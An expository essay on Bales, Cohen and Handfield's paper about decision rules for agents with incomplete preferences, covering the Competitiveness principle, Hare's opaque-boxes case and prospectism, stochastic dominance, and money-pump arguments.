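# Bales, Cohen and Handfield on decision rules for agents with incomplete preferences

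## Incomplete preferences and the Competitiveness principle

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Australasian Journal of Philosophy, 2014), the philosophers Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield ask what agents who cannot rank all possible outcomes may rationally do when they do not know how their actions will turn out. Decision theory, the formal study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, usually assumes that for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or counts them as equally good. Many people seem to break that assumption without being foolish. For example, someone torn between two careers may have no preference and yet not regard them as equally good.

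Bales and colleagues defend a condition that any complete rule for choosing has to meet, though they do not offer such a rule themselves. Under this condition, which they call Competitiveness, an agent may (roughly) take an action if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than any alternative's. They admit that this is a modest demand, but it matters because it conflicts with prospectism, a rule that Caspar Hare proposed in 2010 for agents with incomplete preferences. They also set aside sequences of choices, in which such agents can trade themselves into a loss (a "money pump").

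### Preference, indifference and preferential gaps

In the paper's main example, your mother is gardening in a valley that is about to flood, and your father is picking mushrooms in foothills where an avalanche is coming. You have time to save only one of them, and the other will die. You are close to both, both are in good health, and you have no preference about which to save. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not avalanche victims. If your mother is going to die, you would rather have the counselling than not, but this doesn't settle which parent to save.

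Save Father+ is the outcome in which you save your father and receive the counselling. It is Save Father with a small improvement, which Hare calls a "mild sweetening". In general, A+ stands for a sweetened A.

What the example proves depends on how we define equality in value. Bales and colleagues adapt a definition from the philosopher John Broome, on which A and B are equal in value if and only if neither is better than the other and, for every third thing C, C is better than A exactly when it is better than B, and worse than A exactly when it is worse than B.

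1. You do not prefer Save Father to Save Mother, and you do not prefer Save Mother to Save Father.
2. You prefer Save Father+ to Save Father.
3. If you valued Save Father and Save Mother equally, anything you preferred to one you would also prefer to the other. By line 2, you would then prefer Save Father+ to Save Mother.
4. You do not prefer Save Father+ to Save Mother.
5. So you do not value Save Father and Save Mother equally.

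You prefer neither outcome and you are not indifferent between them. Bales and colleagues say that you hold the two "incommensurate". Gustafsson, who defends the orthodox theory in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), calls this a "preferential gap". He defines it using a single relation, in which the agent considers one option at least as good as another. If the relation holds in only one direction, the agent has a preference. If it holds in both, the agent is indifferent, and if it holds in neither, there is a gap. The axiom of Completeness requires the relation to hold in at least one direction for every pair of options, so an agent with even one gap has incomplete preferences.

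The counselling is essential to the example. In a single choice between two options, a gap looks like indifference, since the agent may choose either. Gustafsson points out that relabelling all of an orthodox agent's indifferences as gaps would make no practical difference. He therefore treats insensitivity to some small improvements and worsenings as the mark of a gap, because slightly improving one option ends indifference but may not close a gap.

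Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument, following Ruth Chang. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version about preferences to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. In a better-known version from Joseph Raz, neither a career as a lawyer nor a career as a clarinettist seems better than the other, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Critics reply that one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, even if we cannot tell. Others think it is vague whether the legal career is better than the musical one, worse, or equally good.

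These replies weaken claims about value more than claims about preference. One career could be better than another without anyone knowing it. It is less plausible that someone who has thought the matter through prefers one parent's survival to the other's and has failed to notice. But line 4 rests on the agent's own account of their attitudes, and a determined critic can say that the agent has not finished deliberating. Chang instead accepts that the two items are neither better, worse nor equal, but holds that they can still stand in a fourth positive relation, being "on a par". Bales and colleagues treat parity and incomparability alike.

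### Why expected utility theory gives no advice

The standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. The agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, with higher numbers for outcomes it likes more. For each action it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ probability of outcome × utility of outcome

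The rational action is the one with the highest total. All of this assumes that suitable numbers exist, but none do for the trio Save Father+, Save Mother and Save Father. Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, gives a short proof for preferences of this shape that applies here. Let the utility of Save Father be r. You prefer neither Save Father nor Save Mother to the other, so the utility of Save Mother must also be r. You prefer Save Father+ to Save Father, so the utility of Save Father+ must be greater than r. But you do not prefer Save Father+ to Save Mother, so the utility of Save Father+ cannot be greater than r. This is a contradiction, and because r could be any number, no assignment of utilities fits these preferences.

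Real numbers cannot represent a gap in preferences, because one of any two real numbers is larger unless they are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out a standard theorem that a utility function can represent preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). An agent with a gap in its preferences over the outcomes at stake therefore has no utilities to multiply by the probabilities.

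Some older decision rules don't use expected utilities. Under maximin, the agent picks the action whose worst outcome is best, and under maximax, the action whose best outcome is best. Bales and colleagues reject both as absurdly extreme. They add that in many realistic decisions every action has the same worst possible outcome, so maximin would permit all of them.

### Two arguments for reforming the theory

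An orthodox theorist can accept all this but say that the fault is the agent's. On this view, if rationality requires complete preferences, a theory of rational choice doesn't need to cover people who lack them. Bales and colleagues give two arguments against this reply.

One argument is that preferential gaps seem rational even when little is at stake. Suppose you have no preference between bowling and a picnic, and then the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents. You would prefer the picnic at the old fare, but it hardly follows that you are now rationally required to go bowling. You may still have no preference between bowling and the picnic at either fare, and Bales and colleagues see no good grounds for calling that irrational.

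The obvious reply is that whatever the person ends up doing reveals what they preferred. On this "revealed preference" view, common among economists, preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose, so Completeness holds automatically because one has to choose. But this changes the meaning of "preference". According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and a person can choose without having reached such a judgement. Gustafsson's reply is more serious because it does not depend on how we define preference. He argues that gaps in preferences are irrational, however natural they feel, because they expose the agent to money pumps.

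The other argument appeals to human limits. People can carry out only finitely many computations in a lifetime and keep only finitely many things in mind at once, but their actions have infinitely many possible outcomes. Completeness seems to require a preference between every two outcomes, and keeping all those preferences consistent would take enormous, perhaps infinite, computing power. Bales and colleagues conclude that decision theory needs reform, because it is supposed to set requirements for finite agents and nobody can be obliged to do the impossible.

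This argument looks weaker. A finite agent can rank infinitely many outcomes by following a short rule, such as "more money is better", without considering each one. An orthodox theorist can also describe complete preferences as an ideal that people approach but don't reach, like perfectly consistent beliefs. And many theorists don't require completeness. Following Richard Jeffrey, they require only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the gaps can be filled without breaking any other requirement of rationality, and a finite agent might well satisfy that.

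This last reply, however, allows that some incomplete preferences are rational. The preferences in the parents example are coherently extendible, because one could complete them by, for instance, ranking Save Father+ first, Save Father second and Save Mother last. If being extendible is enough, the person who faces the flood and the avalanche is already rational but has no utility function to calculate with, so we still need an account of how that person should choose. Bales and colleagues do not expect either argument to persuade a defender of the orthodox theory. They think it more useful to show what an alternative theory would look like, and the rest of their paper is about one requirement on such a theory.

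### From dominance to Competitiveness

Bales, Cohen and Handfield begin with a principle that almost everyone accepts, in Robert Nozick's 1969 version. They divide the ways the world might be into states. One action weakly dominates another if the agent prefers its outcome in at least one state and is indifferent between the two outcomes in all the others. Under Nozick's Dominance Principle, the agent should perform the dominant action rather than the other.

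Without a restriction on what counts as a state, the principle gives terrible advice. If you hear an air-raid siren, you might reason like a fatalist that you will either die in the raid or survive it, and that in both cases you would rather not have spent the time in an uncomfortable shelter. Staying out of the shelter then dominates. The mistake is that going to the shelter makes death less likely, so the probabilities of the two "states" depend on the act. It would be better to divide the possibilities by whether a bomb lands on your street, which going to the shelter does not affect. If one does, you would much rather be in the shelter, so staying out no longer dominates.

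Bales and colleagues therefore consider only states whose probability does not depend on what the agent does. Doody thinks this is stricter than necessary, and that it is enough that the act has no causal influence on the state.

Dominance often doesn't apply when an agent has preferential gaps. In the paper's first table, for example, the agent prefers A+ to A and has preferential gaps between A+ and B and between A and B.

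| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | A+ | A+ |
| Option 2 | A | B |

In the earlier case, let A+ be the picnic at the old fare, A the picnic at the higher fare and B an evening of bowling. Option 1 is A+. Option 2 is to let a friend take you bowling if the lanes are open (state Y) and on the picnic at the higher fare if they are not (state X). In state X you prefer option 1's outcome, A+, to option 2's, A. In state Y you neither prefer A+ to B nor regard them as equal, so Nozick's condition is not met and his principle does not settle which option to choose. Yet Bales and colleagues find it intuitive that option 1 is the only rational choice.

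To account for this they replace "better or equal" with "not worse". Their definitions are these:

- An action is competitive if, in every state, its outcome is not worse than the outcome of any alternative.
- Competitiveness is the principle that a competitive action is rationally permissible.
- Strong Competitiveness is the principle that if one or more available actions are competitive and others are not, rationality requires the agent to perform a competitive one.

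In the table, option 1 is competitive because A+ is not worse than either A or B. Option 2 is not competitive because in state X it gives A where the agent could have had A+. Strong Competitiveness therefore requires the agent to choose option 1. Competitiveness by itself permits option 1 but leaves open whether the agent may also choose option 2.

Bales and colleagues accept both principles but rest their case on Competitiveness alone, which they describe as simpler and even more compelling. That is prudent, because Strong Competitiveness is open to doubt. Doody rejects it outright, and the table suggests a reason to doubt it, since the principle doesn't depend on how likely the states are. Suppose that state X has a probability of one in a million. Option 2 is then almost certain to give B, and the agent has a gap between B and A+. If X were impossible, the agent could choose either option.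 Yet under Strong Competitiveness, a one-in-a-million chance of getting A instead of A+ is enough to make option 2 irrational. It would be strange for such a small chance of missing the sweetening to settle the choice, when even the certainty of getting it doesn't settle the choice between A+ and B.

Doody also observes that the two principles are logically independent. A theory that permitted every action would satisfy Competitiveness but violate Strong Competitiveness, while a theory that required one particular action out of several competitive ones could do the reverse. The intuition about the table is that option 2 is forbidden, so it does not directly support Competitiveness, which forbids nothing. Competitiveness has to be plausible in its own right. Its appeal is that if I can be sure no alternative would have turned out better by my own preferences, it is hard to see what I have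 done wrong.

Competitiveness is also far from a full decision theory, because it places no restriction on most everyday choices involving risk. If you must bet on heads or on tails, for example, each bet does worse than the other in one of the two states, so neither is competitive and the principle does not restrict your choice.

When the agent knows which state is actual, the table has only one column, and Competitiveness reduces to the familiar rule of maximality, which permits an agent to choose any option to which it prefers no available alternative. In a choice among Save Father+, Save Mother and Save Father, maximality permits the first two but not Save Father, because you prefer Save Father+ to Save Father.

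The economist Amartya Sen distinguished maximising from optimising. Optimising means choosing something at least as good as every alternative, while maximising only requires choosing something no worse than any alternative. In the parents case nothing is optimal, since neither Save Father+ nor Save Mother is at least as good as the other, but both are maximal. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen stressed that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging, as in the parents case. Bales and colleagues present Competitiveness as the counterpart for choice under uncertainty to Sen's case for maximising in ethics.

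Chang would not accept maximising as it stands. She thinks a choice must be justified by a positive relation between the options, such as one being better than the other, or the two being equal or on a par. If two options are truly incomparable, the fact that neither is worse does not justify choosing either. Bales and colleagues treat parity and incomparability as the same, so they are committed to permitting the choice in both cases. Someone who agrees with Chang could accept Competitiveness when the outcomes are on a par and reject it when they are incomparable.

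## The dispute over the two opaque boxes

Under Competitiveness, you may take an action if there is no state in which its outcome is worse than an alternative's. Although this principle sounds almost too weak to dispute, Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, had already described a case in which it conflicts with a plausible rule.

You have a preferential gap between two prizes, A and B. Adding a dollar to either prize does not close the gap, so you have no preference between A+ (A and a dollar) and B, or between B+ and A. Someone tosses a fair coin, out of your sight, to decide which prize goes into the left box and which into the right. You then see a dollar go into the right box, and you may keep one box.

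| Two Opaque Boxes | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take right | A+ | B+ |
| Take left | B | A |

You may clearly take the right box. The dispute is over whether you must.

Hare compares this with another game, which Bales and colleagues simplify and call One Opaque Box. The coin decides whether A or B goes into a single box, and you choose between taking the box plus a dollar and taking the box alone.

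| One Opaque Box | A is in the box | B is in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Take box and dollar | A+ | B+ |
| Take box alone | A | B |

Here you must take the dollar, since you prefer the result whichever prize is inside.

### Why prospectism requires the right box

Under prospectism, an action is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some coherent completion of your preferences, that is, on some complete ranking that keeps the preferences you have and fills in the gaps. Suppose that on one completion A has a utility of 10, B has a utility of 4, and a dollar adds 1:

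EU(right) = ½ × 11 + ½ × 5 = 8

EU(left) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7

If you swap the utilities of A and B, the totals stay the same. More generally, for any utility function u that fits a completion,

EU(right) − EU(left) = ½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)].

Both bracketed terms are positive, because every completion keeps your preferences for A+ over A and for B+ over B. The right box therefore has the higher expected utility on every completion, so prospectism forbids taking the left one.

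Competitiveness permits taking either box. If A is in the right box, you are choosing between A+ and B. If B is in the right box, you are choosing between B+ and A. You have no preference in either state, so both actions are competitive. Bales and colleagues count this conflict heavily against prospectism. They also find it implausible that a prospectist must treat the two games as the same decision, and must therefore consider anyone who takes the dollar in one and the left box in the other irrational.

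Hare also described a rule that permits either box, deferentialism, though he leaned towards prospectism. A review of his 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains deferentialism as permission to defer to your better-informed self. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody states it more formally as permission to use a different completion for each state, within certain limits. You can then rank B above A+ in one state and A above B+ in the other, which puts the left box ahead.

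Bales and colleagues like much of this rule, which satisfies Competitiveness, but they note that it violates Strong Competitiveness. They do not explain why, but their first table suggests a reason. In it, option 1 is a sure A+ and option 2 gives either A or B. Suppose the states are equally likely and A is worth 4, A+ is worth 5 and B is worth 10. Option 2 then has an expected utility of 7 and option 1 has 5. Both this rule and prospectism therefore permit option 2, which Strong Competitiveness forbids.

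### The dollar as a reason

Hare gives two arguments that you must take the right box. The simpler one, as Bales and colleagues set it out, goes like this:

1. If you have a reason to do X rather than Y, and no reason to do Y rather than X, you ought to do X.
2. You have a reason to take the right box rather than the left, namely that you will get a dollar.
3. You have no reason to take the left box rather than the right.
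4. So you ought to take the right box.

Bales and colleagues accept line 1 but deny that the dollar is a reason in the required sense. They say a reason must be something you prefer to have, which they think can be understood in two ways. On the first, you must prefer every outcome with the dollar to every outcome without it, and you don't, because you do not prefer A+ to B. On the second, you must prefer the dollar other things being equal. You do, but other things are not equal here, because you must give up the prize in the left box to get the dollar.

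This is not very convincing. On the demanding reading, the dollar would not be a reason in One Opaque Box either, because there too you do not prefer A+ to B. On the weaker reading, taking the right box means giving up an unknown prize, but you also get one, at the same odds.

Their better reply is a counterexample, Two Charitable Boxes. After a fire destroys your belongings, a charity offers you a voucher for either a suit shop (A) or a casual clothes shop (B), and you have a gap between them. A coin toss decides which voucher goes into which box. The charity adds a dollar (D) to the right box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit (S) to both boxes. The best outcome by far is the casual voucher with a suit, because you could dress comfortably and still impress your bosses at the monthly meeting.

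| Two Charitable Boxes | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take right | A + S + D | B + D |
| Take left | B + S | A |

You should take the left box because it offers an even chance of B + S. Yet both boxes offer the same chances of A, B and S, and only the right box has the dollar. If each of these is a separate reason, line 1 requires you to take the right box. Bales and colleagues conclude that we should compare whole outcomes rather than split them into separate reasons.

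The example counts against splitting but not against prospectism, which already works with whole outcomes. Suppose A and B are worth 10 each, the dollar adds 1, the suit adds 2 to A, and B + S is worth 100. The right box has an expected utility of 12 and the left box 55. Prospectism gives the sensible answer on any completion that puts B + S far enough above the rest.

Splitting fails here because a suit is worth far more to someone who also has casual clothes. In Hare's case, the dollar doesn't interact with the prizes in this way. Hare could restrict the argument to goods that don't interact, or restate it in terms of whole outcomes by saying that moving from left to right exchanges an even chance of A for an even chance of A+, and an even chance of B for an even chance of B+.

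Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, attacks line 3 instead, arguing that you do have a reason to take the left box, which is to get whichever prize is in it, and that this is no reason to take the right one. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody defends Hare by asking how you would explain your choice afterwards. You could cite the dollar if you took the right box, but if you took the left one you could not cite the chance of A, the chance of B, or the fact that your prize would be no worse, because all of these hold for the right box too. "Whichever prize is in it" seems no better as an explanation. So Hare's argument survives in a narrower form, but a defender of Competitiveness can still ask why you need a reason specific to the left box when you know that the right one will not bring you an outcome you prefer.

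### The analogy with One Opaque Box

Hare's other argument relies on the idea of a prospect, which lists each possible outcome of an action and its probability, but not which state produces the outcome.

1. In One Opaque Box, you must take the box and the dollar.
2. The prospects in Two Opaque Boxes are the same. One action gives even chances of A+ and B+, and the other gives even chances of A and B.
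3. What you may do depends only on the prospects of your options.
4. So in Two Opaque Boxes you must take the right box.

Bales and colleagues deny line 3. They also argue that our confidence in line 1 comes from dominance, because in One Opaque Box the dollar improves the outcome in every state, and so the odds do not matter. Suppose A goes into the single box if a die lands six, and otherwise B does. You must still take the dollar. Now let A go into the right of two boxes on a six, and B otherwise. If prospectism captured the same intuition, you would expect it to require the right box again. The expected utilities on two completions show that it doesn't:

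| | A = 10, B = 4 | A = 4, B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take right (A+ with probability 1/6, B+ with 5/6) | 6 | 10 |
| Take left (B with probability 1/6, A with 5/6) | 9 | 5 |

Each box is best on one completion of the agent's preferences, so prospectism permits choosing either. Bales and colleagues call this a surprising mismatch between the theory and the intuition behind it.

This need not be a problem for a prospectist. In the die version, the left box offers a much better chance of A, which gives you a reason to take it, so line 2 no longer holds. But the reply does show that One Opaque Box gives little support to line 3, because dominance explains the verdict equally well. Without that support, the argument assumes most of what is in dispute.

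### Stochastic dominance

Later critics defended choosing the right box without relying on prospectism. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, Bader (2018) argues that we should compare gambles by stochastic dominance even when we cannot compare all their outcomes. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to give you something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to.

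Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate the idea with money. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. You would do worse with the first if the coin landed tails, but you should still choose it, because it gives you even chances of $4 and $2 rather than of $3 and $1. In Hare's case, the right box gives you an even chance of something at least as good as A+, and an even chance of something at least as good as B+, while the left box gives you no chance of either. The boxes are equally likely to give you something at least as good as A, and likewise for B, so the right box dominates.

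This principle requires less than prospectism. It does not settle the die version, where the left box is more likely to give something at least as good as A and the right box something at least as good as B. It also avoids one of Doody's objections to prospectism. Suppose the right box contains an extra $20 rather than a dollar. You may pay $2.50 for it, or roll a die, taking the left box on a one and otherwise the right box for free. Rolling turns out better five times in six and, because of the gap between A and B, never worse. But both options give even chances of A and B, and if you value money linearly, a sure $17.50 is worth more than a five-sixths chance of $20, so prospectism requires you to pay. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, so this principle does not require paying. You can therefore reject prospectism because of Doody's objection, or because of the money pump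 in Peterson's (2015) *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, and still think that you must take Hare's right box.

### Deferring to your better-informed self

Francis and Gustafsson argue against the principle that you are permitted to lack a preference for one gamble over another if there is no state in which you prefer its outcome. One argument for the principle, which Hare also considered, is that you already know you would have no preference between the contents of the two boxes if you could look inside, so you may as well have no preference now.

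But you should not always defer to your better-informed self. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. You should be indifferent between them now, but you will not be once you know how the coin landed. Deferring only to positive attitudes may not help, because "preferring one or the other" seems positive, and your informed self will have that attitude. Deferring only to attitudes that decide what to choose does not help either. Your informed self will prefer either a bet on heads or a bet on tails to not betting, but you should not bet at poor odds. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that the argument needs some explanation of why we may defer to a lack of preference in particular.

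The two boxes differ from both counterexamples in a relevant way, because you know that your informed self will favour neither box. In the counterexamples, you know that it will have a preference but not which option it will favour. A defender could therefore limit deference to cases where you know which option your informed self will prefer, or know that it will have no preference, but would still need to justify that limit.

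Schoenfield bases her justification on what decision theory is for. Suppose you want to give money to a meals programme or an arts programme, which are on a par. You have forgotten which office is to the east and which is to the west, but if you drove east you could give a lift to a man with a heavy suitcase. Under her principle, LINK, if you are certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other, you are not required to choose either, so you may drive west. She holds that expected value matters only as a guide to value, and that a theory requiring you to drive east has an "expected-value fetish".

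But LINK is not neutral. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody points out that evidential decision theory, a version of expected utility theory, violates it in Newcomb's problem. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would leave the second box behind. You know that taking both boxes will get you a thousand dollars more than taking only the opaque one. Evidential decision theorists still recommend taking only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there.

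Francis and Gustafsson agree that decision theory should serve our preferences over final outcomes, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose you have a preferential gap between being a lawyer, which pays better, and being a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other swaps the careers and adds a dollar to each salary. Across both states, the two gambles are equally fulfilling, but the second pays more. Like Hare's dollar argument, this one splits outcomes into parts, but pay and fulfilment are at least easier to treat separately than suits and casual clothes.

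### A cycle of three gambles

One could instead defend Competitiveness by comparing outcomes state by state and treating any state with a gap as neutral. Francis and Gustafsson object that this reasoning also supports a stronger principle. If a gamble is never worse than another and in some state better, you must prefer it. For choices between two options, Strong Competitiveness makes the same demand. They test it on three equally likely states:

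| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

In each pair of these gambles, you prefer one gamble's outcome in one state and have gaps in the other two states. Only that gamble is competitive, so Strong Competitiveness requires you to choose it. You must therefore choose G1 over G2 because of state 1, G2 over G3 because of state 2, and G3 over G1 because of state 3. These requirements form a cycle, even though all three gambles give equal chances of A+, A and B. Doody thinks cases of this kind are decisive against Strong Competitiveness.

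If all three gambles are on offer, none is competitive, because each gives A in a state where another gives A+. G3 does better than G1 in state 3, G1 does better than G2 in state 1, and G2 does better than G3 in state 2. Neither principle then applies, so the cycle arises only when the gambles are offered in pairs.

Competitiveness alone does not produce the cycle, because it permits the favoured gamble in each pair without forbidding the other. But it loses any support it drew from its similarity to Strong Competitiveness.

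### The coin-flip proof

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the right box. They assume Transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets you compare two gambles while ignoring any states where they have the same outcome. They call you coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if, given two equally likely states, you are indifferent between a gamble that gives X in the first state and Y in the second and one that gives Y in the first and X in the second.

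Suppose you are coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z. Consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | X | Z | Y |
| H2 | Y | Z | X |
| H3 | Z | Y | X |
| H4 | Z | X | Y |

1. H1 and H2 agree in state 2 and otherwise swap X and Y, so you are indifferent between them.
2. H2 and H3 agree in state 3 and otherwise swap Y and Z, so you are indifferent between them.
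3. H3 and H4 agree in state 1 and otherwise swap X and Y, so you are indifferent between them.
4. By Transitivity, you are indifferent between H1 and H4.
5. H1 and H4 agree in state 3 and otherwise swap X and Z. By the Sure-Thing Principle, you are coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

Let A be eating an apple, B eating an orange, and C eating poison, which is worse than either in every respect you care about. Francis and Gustafsson assume that you are coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes whenever one is at least as good as the other in every respect you care about. On this assumption, you are coin-flip indifferent between A and C and between C and B. By the result above, you are then also coin-flip indifferent between A and B.

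In Hare's case, the right box without its dollar would give A where the left box gives B, and B where the left box gives A, so you are indifferent between it and the left box. You prefer the right box with the dollar to the same box without it. By Transitivity, you must prefer the right box to the left.

Doody argues for the same indifference without the poison. Suppose a coin is tossed and you have two buttons. Pressing the first gives you A on heads, and not pressing it gives you A on tails. Pressing the second gives you B on tails, and not pressing it gives you B on heads. Each button only determines which side of the coin wins you its prize, so you should be indifferent about pressing it. If you value the prizes independently, you should also be indifferent between pressing both, which gives A on heads and B on tails, and pressing neither, which gives B on heads and A on tails.

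Doody advises defenders of principles like Competitiveness to give up Transitivity. This is a natural response, because each step from H1 to H4 swaps a fruit with poison, which you can compare, but the steps together swap the apple and the orange, which you cannot. Bales and colleagues cannot easily follow this advice, because equality, on the definition they adapt from Broome, is automatically transitive. If they apply that definition to gambles, they must deny that one of the steps is a true indifference. They could say, for instance, that you may have a preferential gap between an apple on heads with poison on tails and the same outcomes reversed. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this would mean giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities.

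The remaining premise to challenge is the Sure-Thing Principle, which some philosophers reject because it conflicts with the choices many people make in a set of gambles devised by Maurice Allais. But someone who compares gambles state by state has little reason to care about states in which the gambles have the same outcome. This proof threatens Competitiveness more than either of Hare's arguments does.

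### Negative Dominance

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes a different limit on preferences between gambles. Under Negative Dominance, if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman imagines Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She can play a game in which a coin toss decides whether she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, or gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, but she prefers neither result to what she has now. Lederman thinks she would have no basis for preferring the game, because she can gain one thing only by losing some of the other, which the averages don't show. Yet Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom under which mixing two gambles with the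 same chance of a third does not change your preference between them.

Francis and Gustafsson reply with an example about job offers. You can choose either $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or a mystery package that is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. You might have no preference between the known offer and either of the two possible packages. But the mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if you value both money and holiday linearly, you would presumably prefer the known offer. That preference violates Negative Dominance, which they criticise as an "overall-ranking fetish".

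Negative Dominance does not help to defend the left box. The right box may contain A+ and the left box may contain A. You prefer A+ to A, so you can prefer the right box without violating Negative Dominance. But the job offer is a problem for Competitiveness too. Neither mystery package is worse than the plain offer, so Competitiveness permits you to gamble, even though the gamble gives you on average $10,000 and five days of holiday less than the plain offer. Lederman's point about Mira is the best available defence, since you would never receive the average package, only one of two that you do not rank below the plain offer.

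## Money pumps and choices made in sequence

Competitiveness applies to one choice at a time. Agents with incomplete preferences face a further problem when they make several choices in a row, even if they know the outcome of each.

Bales and colleagues illustrate it with a series of swaps. You hold A. You have preferential gaps between A and B and between A and B+, and you like B+ enough to pay ten cents to get it instead of B. A trader makes you three offers:

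1. Swap A for B. You have no preference, so you may accept.
2. Pay ten cents to swap B for B+. You prefer B+ even at that price, so you must accept.
3. Swap B+ for A. Again you have no preference, so you may accept.

You now have A again, and ten cents less than you started with. If you began with ten dollars and the trader repeats the round a hundred times, you will have A and no money.

This money pump involves no uncertainty, so Competitiveness reduces to maximality and permits every swap. If the agent compares whole plans before the first offer, Competitiveness no longer permits every swap.

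| Plan | What you end up with |
|---|---|
| Keep A | A |
| Swap for B and stop | B |
| Swap for B, pay for B+ and stop | B+, less ten cents |
| Make all three swaps | A, less ten cents |

Making all three swaps is worse than keeping A, so that plan is not competitive. Stopping at B is not competitive either, because you would rather pay for B+. The other two plans are competitive, and Strong Competitiveness requires you to carry out one of them. Competitiveness alone forbids nothing, so it cannot rule out making all three swaps. However, the objections to Strong Competitiveness all involve uncertainty, and in this case the principle requires only that you choose a maximal plan.

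Comparing plans at the start does not help if you later ignore the comparison. Once you have paid for B+, you still have no preference between keeping it and taking A. You need some reason to take into account that you could have kept A for free.

Bales and colleagues set this problem aside because it is a large topic and because many other theories of choice face it too. They mention two possible remedies in a note. One, which they associate with Edward McClennen and Michael Bratman, is resolute choice, where you make a plan and keep to it. The other, from Michael Mandler, is to take your past decisions into account when you make a new one. They conclude that a satisfactory theory must avoid money pumps, but leave open whether anyone can provide such a theory.

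### Being permitted to lose

In this example, you are rationally required to accept the paid swap, but you could refuse either of the others. Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires you to go along at every step, and "non-forcing" if you may go along but at some step need not. A non-forcing pump is an unreliable way to make money, because you might stop after swapping A for B, which need not benefit the trader or harm you.

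A theory may be bad even if it only permits a sure loss. Peterson rejects prospectism on this ground, showing that it permits a series of choices that you know in advance will end in such a loss. A simple example is what Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. You can keep A, or give it up for a choice between B and A−, where A− is a slightly worse ("soured") version of A. On one coherent completion of your preferences, B is better than A, so prospectism permits you to give up A. On another, A− is better than B, so prospectism then permits you to take A−, even though every completion ranks A above A−.

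This does not favour Competitiveness over prospectism. Applied one choice at a time, Competitiveness permits the same two steps.

A prospectist could instead consult all the completions together, an approach known as ensemble prospectism. One simple version counts them. There are five ways to fit B into a ranking that puts A above A−. Three put A above B, and three put B above A−, with one tie and one contrary ranking in each case. If you follow the majority, you keep A and the pump never starts. But the count favours A over B only because A− is on the list. If you replaced A− with a soured B, it would favour B over A. The count therefore avoids the loss by arbitrarily settling a choice that the agent's preferences leave open.

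### Gustafsson's argument that preferences must be complete

Gustafsson wants a pump that works on agents who know every offer in advance, and that forces them to lose. The argument starts from the single-souring pump:

1. If you give up A and then take A−, you pay for something you could have kept for free, so your sequence of choices is irrational.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and your beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
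3. Taking A− is not irrational, because only the options still open to you matter, and you do not prefer B to A−.
4. So giving up A is irrational if you go on to take A−.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what you in fact choose later.
6. So giving up A is irrational even if you go on to take B.

The conclusion is a rule of precaution, under which you should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave you with a worse version of it and cannot give you anything you prefer to that worse version. The rule protects you from the single-souring pump but exposes you to a longer one, the Precaution Money Pump. You start with A and know that you will receive up to four offers. A−− is a soured A−, and B− is a soured B.

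| Offer | If you accept | If you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | You go on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | You go on to offer 3 |
| 3 | B | You go on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | You keep A |

Suppose you reason backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 you have a gap between A and B−, so you might take either. At offer 3, precaution requires you to take B, since refusing could leave you with B− and could not get you anything you prefer to B. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between A−− and B, and you might take either. At offer 1, precaution requires you to take A−, since refusing could leave you with A−−. So you must pay to keep A, which you could have kept for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson adds that if your gaps also persist despite small differences in money, a trader could chain many such pumps together and get you to pay a large sum at the outset to avoid them.

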